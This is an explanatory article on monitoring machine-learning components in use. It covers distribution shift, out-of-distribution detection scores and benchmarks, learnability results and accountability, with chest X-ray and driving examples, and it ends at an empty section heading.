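# Monitoring black-box AI components on unfamiliar data, and the testing that accountability requires

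## What is being monitored, and what makes data unfamiliar?

A machine-learning program learns its task from examples, and monitoring means checking the program while it is in use. A monitor raises an alarm, or rejects a case, when the program's inputs, internal signals or outputs look wrong. Monitoring is needed because the examples come from a particular place and period, but people go on using the program elsewhere and later. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the data has changed, whether the program now makes more mistakes, and whether anyone can prove it to a regulator, a court or a customer.

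### Learned components and who can see inside them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. A training procedure adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the model as one component among several in a larger system. In a driverless car, one learned component may detect pedestrians while another keeps the car in its lane. In a chatbot that answers from company documents, one component retrieves the documents and another writes the reply.

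What counts as one component depends on the observer's position. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor would see a single component, while the company's engineers would see a language model, filters on its output, review queues and some layers of customisation.

Engineers call a learned component a black box, and it is one even to its owner, who can read every number in it but cannot derive from those numbers a rule such as "report pneumonia when the lower lung is cloudy". Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that, for networks that interpret images, a safety rule written in terms of neuron values would give a safety engineer no useful information. They also observe that developers mostly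 turn to machine learning because nobody could write a full specification of the task. So there is often no document to compare the component's behaviour with.

Access to a model is a separate matter from this opacity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. White-box access, which the developer typically has, covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. A company that deploys somebody else's model usually has grey-box access, which covers logs, configuration and the instructions in force, but not the model's weights or training data. A regulator who arrives after an accident may have only black-box access, meaning inputs, outputs and whatever else is observable from outside. In practice the levels are less distinct, and an investigator may have the weights without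 the training data, or the logs without the instructions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as neuron activations. Both uses fit a broad definition of grey-box access as anything more than inputs and outputs but less than full access to the weights and training data.

### Four ways for the data to change

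A data distribution describes which cases turn up and how often. Imagine every chest X-ray that a hospital will take this year, each with its correct diagnosis attached. Write x for the image and y for the diagnosis. Then P(x) says how common each sort of image is, and P(y) how common each diagnosis is. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, says how likely each diagnosis is for a particular image. P(x|y) runs the other way and describes what the images of patients with a particular diagnosis look like. The four are tied together:

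P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Supervised learning, which trains on examples labelled with correct answers, assumes that this joint distribution is the same in use as in training. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) counts any change in the distribution over time as drift, whichever factor changes.

The factors can change independently. In a hypothetical case, Hospital A trains a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" and "fluid around the lung", and Hospital B buys it.

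**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone, so P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Hospital B's older scanner produces grainier images, but the right diagnosis for any given image is the same as at hospital A. This shift would not harm a perfect classifier, but a real one fits well where training images were plentiful and less well elsewhere, as Dombrowski and colleagues explain. A change in P(x) can therefore move many cases into a region where the fit is poor.

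**Label shift**, also called prevalence shift or prior probability shift, occurs when class frequencies P(y) change but P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose 10% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B, and the disease looks identical on film at both. A hazy patch appears on 80% of pneumonia images and 10% of all others. Among 1,000 patients at hospital A, 80 with pneumonia and 90 without it have the patch, so a patch means pneumonia 47% of the time. Among 1,000 patients at hospital B, 16 with pneumonia and 98 without it have the patch, so a patch means pneumonia only 14% of the time. A classifier that assumes hospital A's pneumonia rate will flag far too many patients at hospital B.

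In the arithmetic above, P(y|x) changed even though the disease looks the same as before. Yet *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) held fixed. Under that definition, P(y) could change only if P(x) changed, which is covariate shift. The usual definition, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out, holds P(x|y) fixed instead. It suits medicine better because the disease causes the appearance of the image.

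**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, meaning that P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, hospital A's radiologists record a certain faint patch as pneumonia, while hospital B's do so only if a laboratory test confirms it. In a less artificial example from Dombrowski and colleagues, a radiologist might have labelled a pattern of patchy opacity as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The images don't have to change for this to happen, so a monitor that examines only images will miss it.

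**Semantic shift** occurs when data contains classes that were absent from training. Hospital B treats patients with collapsed lungs, a class for which P(y) was zero in training and is now above zero. The classifier has no output for a collapsed lung, so it cannot classify one correctly. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) also associates the term with unseen classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) extends it to label shift and concept shift. Because usage varies, comparing papers by their formulas is more reliable than comparing them by their terms.

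In practice, moving a network from one hospital to another mixes these shifts. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random case with a given finding above a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from a Boston hospital averaged 0.893 over six findings on new images from the same hospital, but 0.510 on images from Stanford, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on a collection in Maryland, dropped only from 0.913 on images from that collection to 0.895 on Spanish images.

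These collections differed in their scanners, their patients, and the software that extracted the labels. Even after the researchers rebalanced the data, pneumonia made up 9% of the labels in the Boston data and under 3% in the Spanish data. The results show that moving a classifier to a different collection can ruin its performance, but they don't show which difference was responsible.

### Permitted, familiar and correct

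"Unfamiliar" suggests a single boundary with safe inputs on one side. There are at least three boundaries, and they do not coincide.

Engineers deliberately set one of these boundaries, the operational design domain (ODD), by stating the conditions under which a system is meant to work. For learned parts of aircraft systems, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD using conditions such as environment, geography and time of day. For the hospital's classifier, it might be "adults, standing, front view".

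Another boundary surrounds the inputs that could have come from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs outside it are out-of-distribution (OOD). This boundary need not match that of the operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues used computer-generated runway images in an experiment on landing aircraft, and about a third of the original training set lay outside the ODD.

The remaining set is the model scope, which contains the inputs on which a given component is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

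D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f is the component and Ω an imaginary oracle that returns the correct answer, or ground truth, for every input. The scope belongs to one particular model. Train a different network on the same images and the ODD and the training distribution stay where they were, while the scope moves.

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the differences with traffic signs. A car built for Europe is outside its ODD when it meets a Chinese sign. A rare European sign with only a few photographs in the training set is inside the ODD but barely familiar. The car may also misread a sign that is inside the ODD and familiar from the training set, because the network failed to learn it.

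Guérin and colleagues show the mismatch between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions with small photographs of animals and vehicles. As they increased the brightness in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no principled way to say at which step the photographs became unfamiliar, and they conclude that only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution. The network still recognised a cat at the highest brightness, which they call model generalisation, and misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog, which they call an in-distribution error. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs would therefore reject the correctly classified cat and accept the misclassified frog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set often contains examples that the finished classifier gets wrong.

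Model scope is the set that matters for safety, but nobody can determine it without ground truth, which in deployment often arrives late or never. A patient's diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, or the patient may go elsewhere. What is treated as ground truth can also be wrong. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report in which a radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia. Labelling software still marked it as pneumonia, apparently because it contained the word. When two radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from two of the collections, they disagreed with a substantial number. An error rate measured against such labels therefore partly reflects errors in the labels themselves.

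### Before release and after it

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, distinguish testing from monitoring. Testing takes place at particular moments before release, under controlled conditions and usually with known answers, while monitoring runs continuously on live data. A tester can therefore count errors, but someone running a monitor often has to infer them from indirect signs. Testing cannot replace monitoring, because no test set covers every situation that a component will meet. In the safety engineering that Hodge and colleagues describe, engineers set requirements for each learned component, independent testers check them before release, and monitoring afterwards shows whether the assumptions behind those tests still hold.

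The indirect signs can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Leest and colleagues imagine a shop whose software predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off when visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, which is harmless. A rival's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format, so that visits still happen but aren't counted. The statistics look alike in all three cases. Failures can also occur with no detectable shift.

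The right response to an alarm also depends on whether it concerns one case or many. If a single X-ray is odd, it should be set aside, on the assumption that the classifier still works for other patients. A lasting change in the incoming X-rays calls for re-evaluating the classifier, and perhaps retraining or withdrawing it.

A monitor can draw on three sources of information:

- **Inputs.** A check on brightness, or on an aircraft's position, can reject a case before the component has processed it.
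- **Internal signals.** The monitor compares neuron activations with those that accompanied correct answers in training. This needs more than black-box access.
- **Outputs.** Low confidence is one warning sign. Another is an object that a detector reports in one video frame and loses in the next.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's guidance has the same three targets and calls the internal one "situation representation". The choice of target affects what an alarm means. Dario and colleagues point out that an anomaly in internal signals or outputs may come from a strange input or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one, and the alarm alone does not show which. The choice also affects what a monitor can detect. In medical images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing outputs worked best for changes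 in disease prevalence, whereas changes of scanner mostly called for comparing features of the images themselves.

### Who has to answer for a component

Even when a monitor correctly detects that a component has failed, whether anyone has to answer for the failure depends on people and institutions. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Publishing documents may help a forum, but it is therefore not enough for accountability.

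The actor has to be a person or an organisation, because a classifier cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) therefore has the forum question a responsible party about an AI system. One obstacle Kun identifies is that the forum often needs that party's cooperation to get detailed information.

Finding that party is hard when several companies have each supplied a component. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, including the problem of "many hands". She and her co-authors revisit these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) applies the "many hands" problem to reused components, explaining that a forum can hardly work out on its own who is responsible for each one, let alone demand changes.

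Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside company's classifier reports a mental health crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the employee ends up the subject of a formal report. An audit of the whole system would record the bad outcome but not show whether the fault lay in the retrieved messages, the classifier or the language model, so the forum would not know which company to question or which should make the repair. To find out, it needs a record of each component's input and output, and evidence of whether the output was correct for that input. Even this may not be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the risk sometimes arises from the interaction between parts rather than from any one supplier's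 decision.

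## Can a monitor tell that a single input is unfamiliar?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a monitor that scores each input separately, compares the score with a threshold, and accepts or rejects the input. Engineers can usually add one to a finished component without retraining it. Pooling many inputs would reveal smaller changes, but a hospital that has to decide about one X-ray can't wait to collect more.

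### Four scores

Hospital A's chest X-ray classifier has three classes, and its last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each. Suppose the logits for one image are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each exponential by their total, so the results add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Here the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and their total is 58.3.

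**Maximum softmax probability** (MSP) is the largest of the probabilities. With f_k(x) for the logit of class k,

MSP(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94

The monitor rejects the image if the network's confidence is too low. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline after finding that networks tend to be less confident on images from classes they were never trained on.

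**Energy** uses the total itself:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = −log 58.3 = −4.07

The monitor treats low-energy images as familiar and rejects those whose energy is above the threshold. (Some papers leave out the minus sign and reverse the rule.) Energy and MSP can disagree because only energy can reflect weak evidence for every class at once. If every logit falls by 3, to 1, −2 and −3, MSP is still 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy rises to −1.07.

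**Mahalanobis distance** works on features, the values in the layer just before the logits. Write z(x) for the features of image x. Engineers run the training images through the network, compute the average features μ_c for each class c, and estimate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

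The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count more where training images vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2, another has 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. A deviation of 1 in the first feature then adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 4.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** does without class averages. It measures how far the image's features are from z_(k), the features of the k-th closest training image:

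D_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

For both distances, a large value suggests an unfamiliar image.

The scores need different levels of access. MSP works with black-box access if the component returns its probabilities and not just a label. Diers and Pigorsch built a detector that needs the same access. It learns what sets of probabilities usually look like on validation images and flags unusual ones. Energy needs the logits, which a monitor can't recover from the probabilities, as the example with the lowered logits shows. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance need internal signals for each new image and features from the training images. A hospital that bought its classifier will often have neither. It could measure distances in a separate network, but the score would then describe what is unfamiliar to that network, not to the classifier.

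### From a ranking to an alarm

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, applied here to a random familiar input x and a random unfamiliar input x′, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′))

Here s is any score that is higher for more familiar inputs, so energy and the two distances need a change of sign. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that AUROC depends only on the two distributions. It is therefore the same whether unfamiliar inputs make up 1% of the stream or half of it.

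That frequency matters a great deal to someone who has to act on alarms. Suppose 1% of the hospital's X-rays are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 X-rays, the detector flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, but a working monitor has to use one. Papers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. They call this share FPR@95, for false positive rate, because "positive" here means familiar. The detector in the example has an FPR@95 of 5%, which would be excellent on most benchmarks.

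Improving the score without moving the threshold would hardly help the hospital. The conventional threshold is set to reject 5% of familiar images, so even if a detector caught all 100 unfamiliar X-rays, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the hospital would have to reject only about 1% of familiar images and still catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

### What the scores measure

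Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Better thresholds would not fix this more basic problem. MSP and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training images. Neither is the same as whether the input came from another distribution. The classifier is trained to tell its own classes apart, so it can ignore differences between distributions that don't help with that.

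In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to sort small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance. In a similar test, a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks.

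These are toy classifiers with two or three classes, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three sets of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each pairing of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on features left out of the training. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

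"Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate some of what it missed. But the result suggests that the network had lost much of the relevant information by its last layers.

A second experiment concerns information the network did keep. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They then computed Mahalanobis distance using only the number of directions that worked best. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, so including directions that don't help makes the ordinary Mahalanobis score much worse. But which directions help depends on the kind of unfamiliar input. Those that helped one network detect ImageNet-OOD images made it worse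 at detecting images from Textures and iNaturalist. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect therefore can't choose the directions in advance.

Scores based on confidence can flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar when those inputs are ambiguous. For example, a good classifier should be unsure how to label a photograph of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, even if everything in it is familiar. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with ImageNet-OOD images, AUROC was only around 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar close-ups of striped surfaces as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar sets, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

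A larger study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), supports this part of the argument. It tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images in different ways. MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but this fell to 0.68 when the network had misclassified the familiar images. Nearest-neighbour distance fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, and GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, stayed at 0.90. MSP therefore partly detects mistakes, which may be useful if the aim is to prevent them but makes it a poor test of unfamiliarity.

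### Remedies and their limits

Researchers have proposed many remedies, and Li and colleagues tested most of the popular ones.

One is to train with example outliers. In outlier exposure, developers collect images that belong to none of the classes and add a term to the training objective:

L = E_familiar[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, u gives every class the same probability, and λ sets how much the outliers count. The network learns to make low-confidence predictions on outliers. Diers and Pigorsch instead left the network unchanged and used photographs of food as outliers, training a second classifier to distinguish the network's outputs on these from its outputs on familiar images. They report that this classifier could also detect unfamiliar images unrelated to food.

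Li and colleagues agree that outlier exposure improves detection on most benchmarks with unseen classes. In their test it didn't help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs they had used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%, because the network had been trained to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of pictures. For hospital B, with its grainy scanner, that loss would outweigh the better detection, because a grainy image of pneumonia should still get the right diagnosis.

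Another option is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They object that the examples have to resemble whatever turns up later. Diers and Pigorsch's more hopeful finding is consistent with this but suggests that the resemblance can sometimes be loose.

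Some developers train several networks, or a distribution over networks, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But disagreement shrinks as training data grows, because more data leaves less room for the networks' settings to differ. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that this kind of detection got worse as the amount of familiar data increased.

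Generative models look more promising at first, because they estimate p(x), the probability density of the input itself. But Bayes' rule gives

P(unfamiliar | x) ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

and p(x) supplies only the bottom of the fraction. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If each species makes up half the pictures, any one breed of dog is 100 times rarer than a breed of cat, so a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would rate an ordinary dog as far more unusual than a cat. That is no use for spotting an aeroplane. In one of their experiments with ImageNet features, detection improved steadily as they made the model of p(x) worse. A modern image generator, the Diffusion Transformer, did reasonably well on iNaturalist and failed badly on Textures.

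Scale helps. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP missed 77% of unfamiliar images with a standard ResNet-50 and 56% with DINOv2, a much larger network trained on images from across the internet. Even with DINOv2, the oracle's error was over 5%, and practical detectors did worse. Li and colleagues still recommend broad pre-training as a partial remedy.

### How far the benchmarks have moved

Detectors keep improving on benchmarks. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for the Swin-T network on the five unfamiliar image sets of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. On average, MSP let through 58% of unfamiliar images, nearest-neighbour distance 52%, and the paper's new score 39%. On the hardest set, the new score still let through 70%.

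A detector that works well on one network may work poorly on another. Krumpl and colleagues ranked ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's activations, among the top five detectors across their ResNet-50 networks, but on Swin-T its average AUROC was 0.45, worse than guessing. They found that the pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. More accurate classifiers also weren't reliably easier to monitor. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly as newer training methods pushed accuracy higher.

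Tuning complicates the comparison further. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and Krumpl and colleagues chose these using a validation set that included unfamiliar images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) repeats the search for settings on each benchmark, on the grounds that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural photographs. A hospital can't tune a detector this way if it has no examples of the unfamiliar images it will encounter.

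The choice of unfamiliar images matters even more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier, with ImageNet photographs as the familiar images. The table gives the best result any detector achieved on each set, which overstates the performance a real user would get, because a user has to pick one detector beforehand.

| Unfamiliar images | Let through (FPR@95) | AUROC |
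|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last two rows show that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a working threshold. Fi-ImageNet-1k has the slightly higher AUROC, yet far more of its images go undetected. The ImageNet-OOD figure may also overstate how well unfamiliar images are detected, because its images come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which EVA02-L had already been trained. Li and colleagues saw detection rise sharply for other networks that had also been trained on ImageNet-21k.

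Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard because people had already mistaken each of its images for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues searched ImageNet's validation set for photographs that belong to none of the classes and had been included by mistake, such as a fish called a Denison barb labeled "electric ray". They kept 655 images on which their annotators fully agreed. Because the images were selected this way, the 65% figure is not an estimate of what a detector would miss in ordinary use.

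The set also makes "unfamiliar" harder to define. These photographs went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so statistically they came from the same distribution, and the training set presumably contains similar mistakes. The images are unfamiliar only because the list of classes has no correct label for them.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried detectors based on vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can measure how well a phrase fits an image. A method called NegLabel compares the image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of "negative" names for other things. Write a(x, t) for the similarity between image x and name t, exponentiated as in softmax. The score is

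s(x) = Σ_familiar a(x, t) / ( Σ_familiar a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t) )

and the monitor rejects the image if too little of the similarity falls on familiar names. Such a detector can run beside a black-box component, since it needs only the input and the list of classes. It also comes closer to what Li and colleagues ask for, because it contains an explicit guess about what else the image might be.

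How well this works depends on the list of negative names. With SigLIP 2, one of the strongest of these models, the best score without negative names let through 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Adding 5,000 words from a general dictionary as negative names reduced this to 68.9%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked a GPT model for 20 close relatives of each familiar class, 51.3% got through. When they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, which no real monitor would have, 6.0% got through.

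So this model's features were good enough, but it lacked knowledge of the alternatives. This result counts against the idea that unfamiliar images are bound to be indistinguishable from familiar ones inside a network. It also supports Li and colleagues' objection to the extra class, since the detector works well only when someone has anticipated what will appear.

### What the theory rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study mathematically whether this dependence on anticipation is a weakness of current methods or of the task itself. An algorithm receives n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, and has to choose a detector from a fixed family. They call detection learnable if, as n grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the family could achieve.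 This has to hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If every pair is allowed, they prove that detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one region contains half of all familiar inputs and all of the unfamiliar ones, and let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector that rejects the whole region has an error rate of (1 − α)/2, and one that accepts it has an error rate of α. Accepting is better when α is below one third, and rejecting is better above that. The training data contains only familiar inputs, so no amount of it provides information about α.

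Ruling out overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for distributions that share no inputs at all, under three assumptions:

- The family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs it can label in every possible way. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size satisfy this.
- For every input, at least one detector in the family would reject it.
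- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

Finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a classifier can learn from enough examples. That guarantee fails for detecting unfamiliar inputs because the training data contains no examples of what the algorithm should reject.

Fang and colleagues also prove that fully connected networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs that don't overlap with familiar ones, if the set of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The set of possible digital images is finite, but it is so large that the theorem is of little practical help to an engineer with 50,000 images. A more useful result is that nearest-neighbour detection works for "far" inputs, those always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, given enough data and mild further conditions. The 2024 version shows that measuring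 performance by AUROC instead of error rates does not remove the impossibility results.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. This is true even if the algorithm can choose any detector and the number of examples it needs can vary with the distribution, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie. But detection becomes possible if there is a fixed distance between the two kinds of input, or if they don't overlap and one of the two densities is smooth enough. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data happens to have properties like these.

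Detection can still succeed on a particular problem, because the theorems concern guarantees that hold across a whole class of distributions. They do bear on Li and colleagues' claim that the trouble lies in current methods and not in any fundamental difficulty of detection. That claim is fair for dogs and trucks, which anybody can tell apart, but less convincing in general, since even a method that estimated P(unfamiliar | x) directly would need an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. For the hospital, assuming that they lie far from familiar ones is safe enough if the concern is someone uploading a holiday photograph. The same assumption is much harder to justify for a small collapsed lung, which may look almost the same on film as a healthy one.

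## Does rejecting unfamiliar inputs prevent failures?

A monitor is meant to keep a component's mistakes out of the rest of the system. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs does this indirectly, and Guérin and colleagues call it a proxy task. It assumes that what a network can handle is the same as what its training data contained. They argue that researchers should instead judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, which they call out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. This test needs little extra work, because anyone with labelled test images can run the component on them and see which outputs are wrong.

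### What a perfect detector would miss

To measure how good the proxy is, Guérin and colleagues simulated a flawless OOD detector. They could do this because they knew which test images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets. Some sets contained classes absent from training, others blurred, brightened or pixelated pictures, and others adversarial attacks, which are images altered on purpose to make a network fail. With two network designs, this made 54 tests.

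The perfect detector caught the largest share of the network's errors on new classes, because the network is always wrong about a class it has no label for. Even so, the median share caught was below 93%, because the network also misclassified some familiar images, which the detector accepted. On altered pictures and attacks, the detector caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

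These results make the proxy look better than it is, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of the tests. Suppose a classifier gets 7% of familiar images wrong, along with every image from a new class. If 500 of 1,000 images come from new classes, a perfect detector of new classes catches 500 of 535 errors, or 93%. If only 10 images come from new classes, it catches 10 of 79 errors, or 13%.

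How well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs is also a poor basis for choosing between monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently at catching unfamiliar images than at catching errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at detecting failures.

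Changing the target also changes which data engineers should use to fit a monitor. Most monitors learn what is normal from the component's whole training set, including any inputs the component gets wrong. One of the networks in these experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues left such images out when fitting a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall within ranges seen in training. The average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

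Guérin and colleagues still recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose scoring both how familiar the input is and how likely the component's answer is to be right, and accepting the answer only if each score passes its own threshold. They found that adding a familiarity score to a confidence score helped when unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but made little difference when they were similar.

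### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine:

- **ODD monitors** check the stated operating conditions, often using other sensors. Most apply fixed rules, such as a limit on altitude, which engineers can verify.
- **OOD monitors** compare the input itself with the training data, without using the component.
- **OMS monitors** look for signs of error in the component's internal signals or outputs.

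Under this scheme, maximum softmax probability and distances between a classifier's own features belong to OMS monitoring, although researchers usually present them as OOD detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe an image that fails to activate the internal features the network relies on. Its monitor checked 34 of 512 such features and detected whether a cropped picture contained a runway, with an AUROC of 0.96. This doesn't show that the monitor detects errors in general, because a network can misplace a runway that is plainly in the picture.

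Three measures allow a comparison between all these monitors. For a component that is simply right or wrong on each case, they are shares of all cases:

- **Safety gain (SG):** the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- **Residual hazard (RH):** the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- **Availability cost (AC):** the component is right and the monitor rejects its output.

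Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. A monitor can therefore cut residual hazard just by rejecting a lot. One that rejected half of all cases at random would halve it, yet the outputs it accepted would be no more reliable than before. The error rate among accepted cases reveals this. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on when language models should decline to answer, calls it selective risk, and calls the share of cases accepted coverage. In terms of the three measures,

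selective risk = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

### Finding a runway

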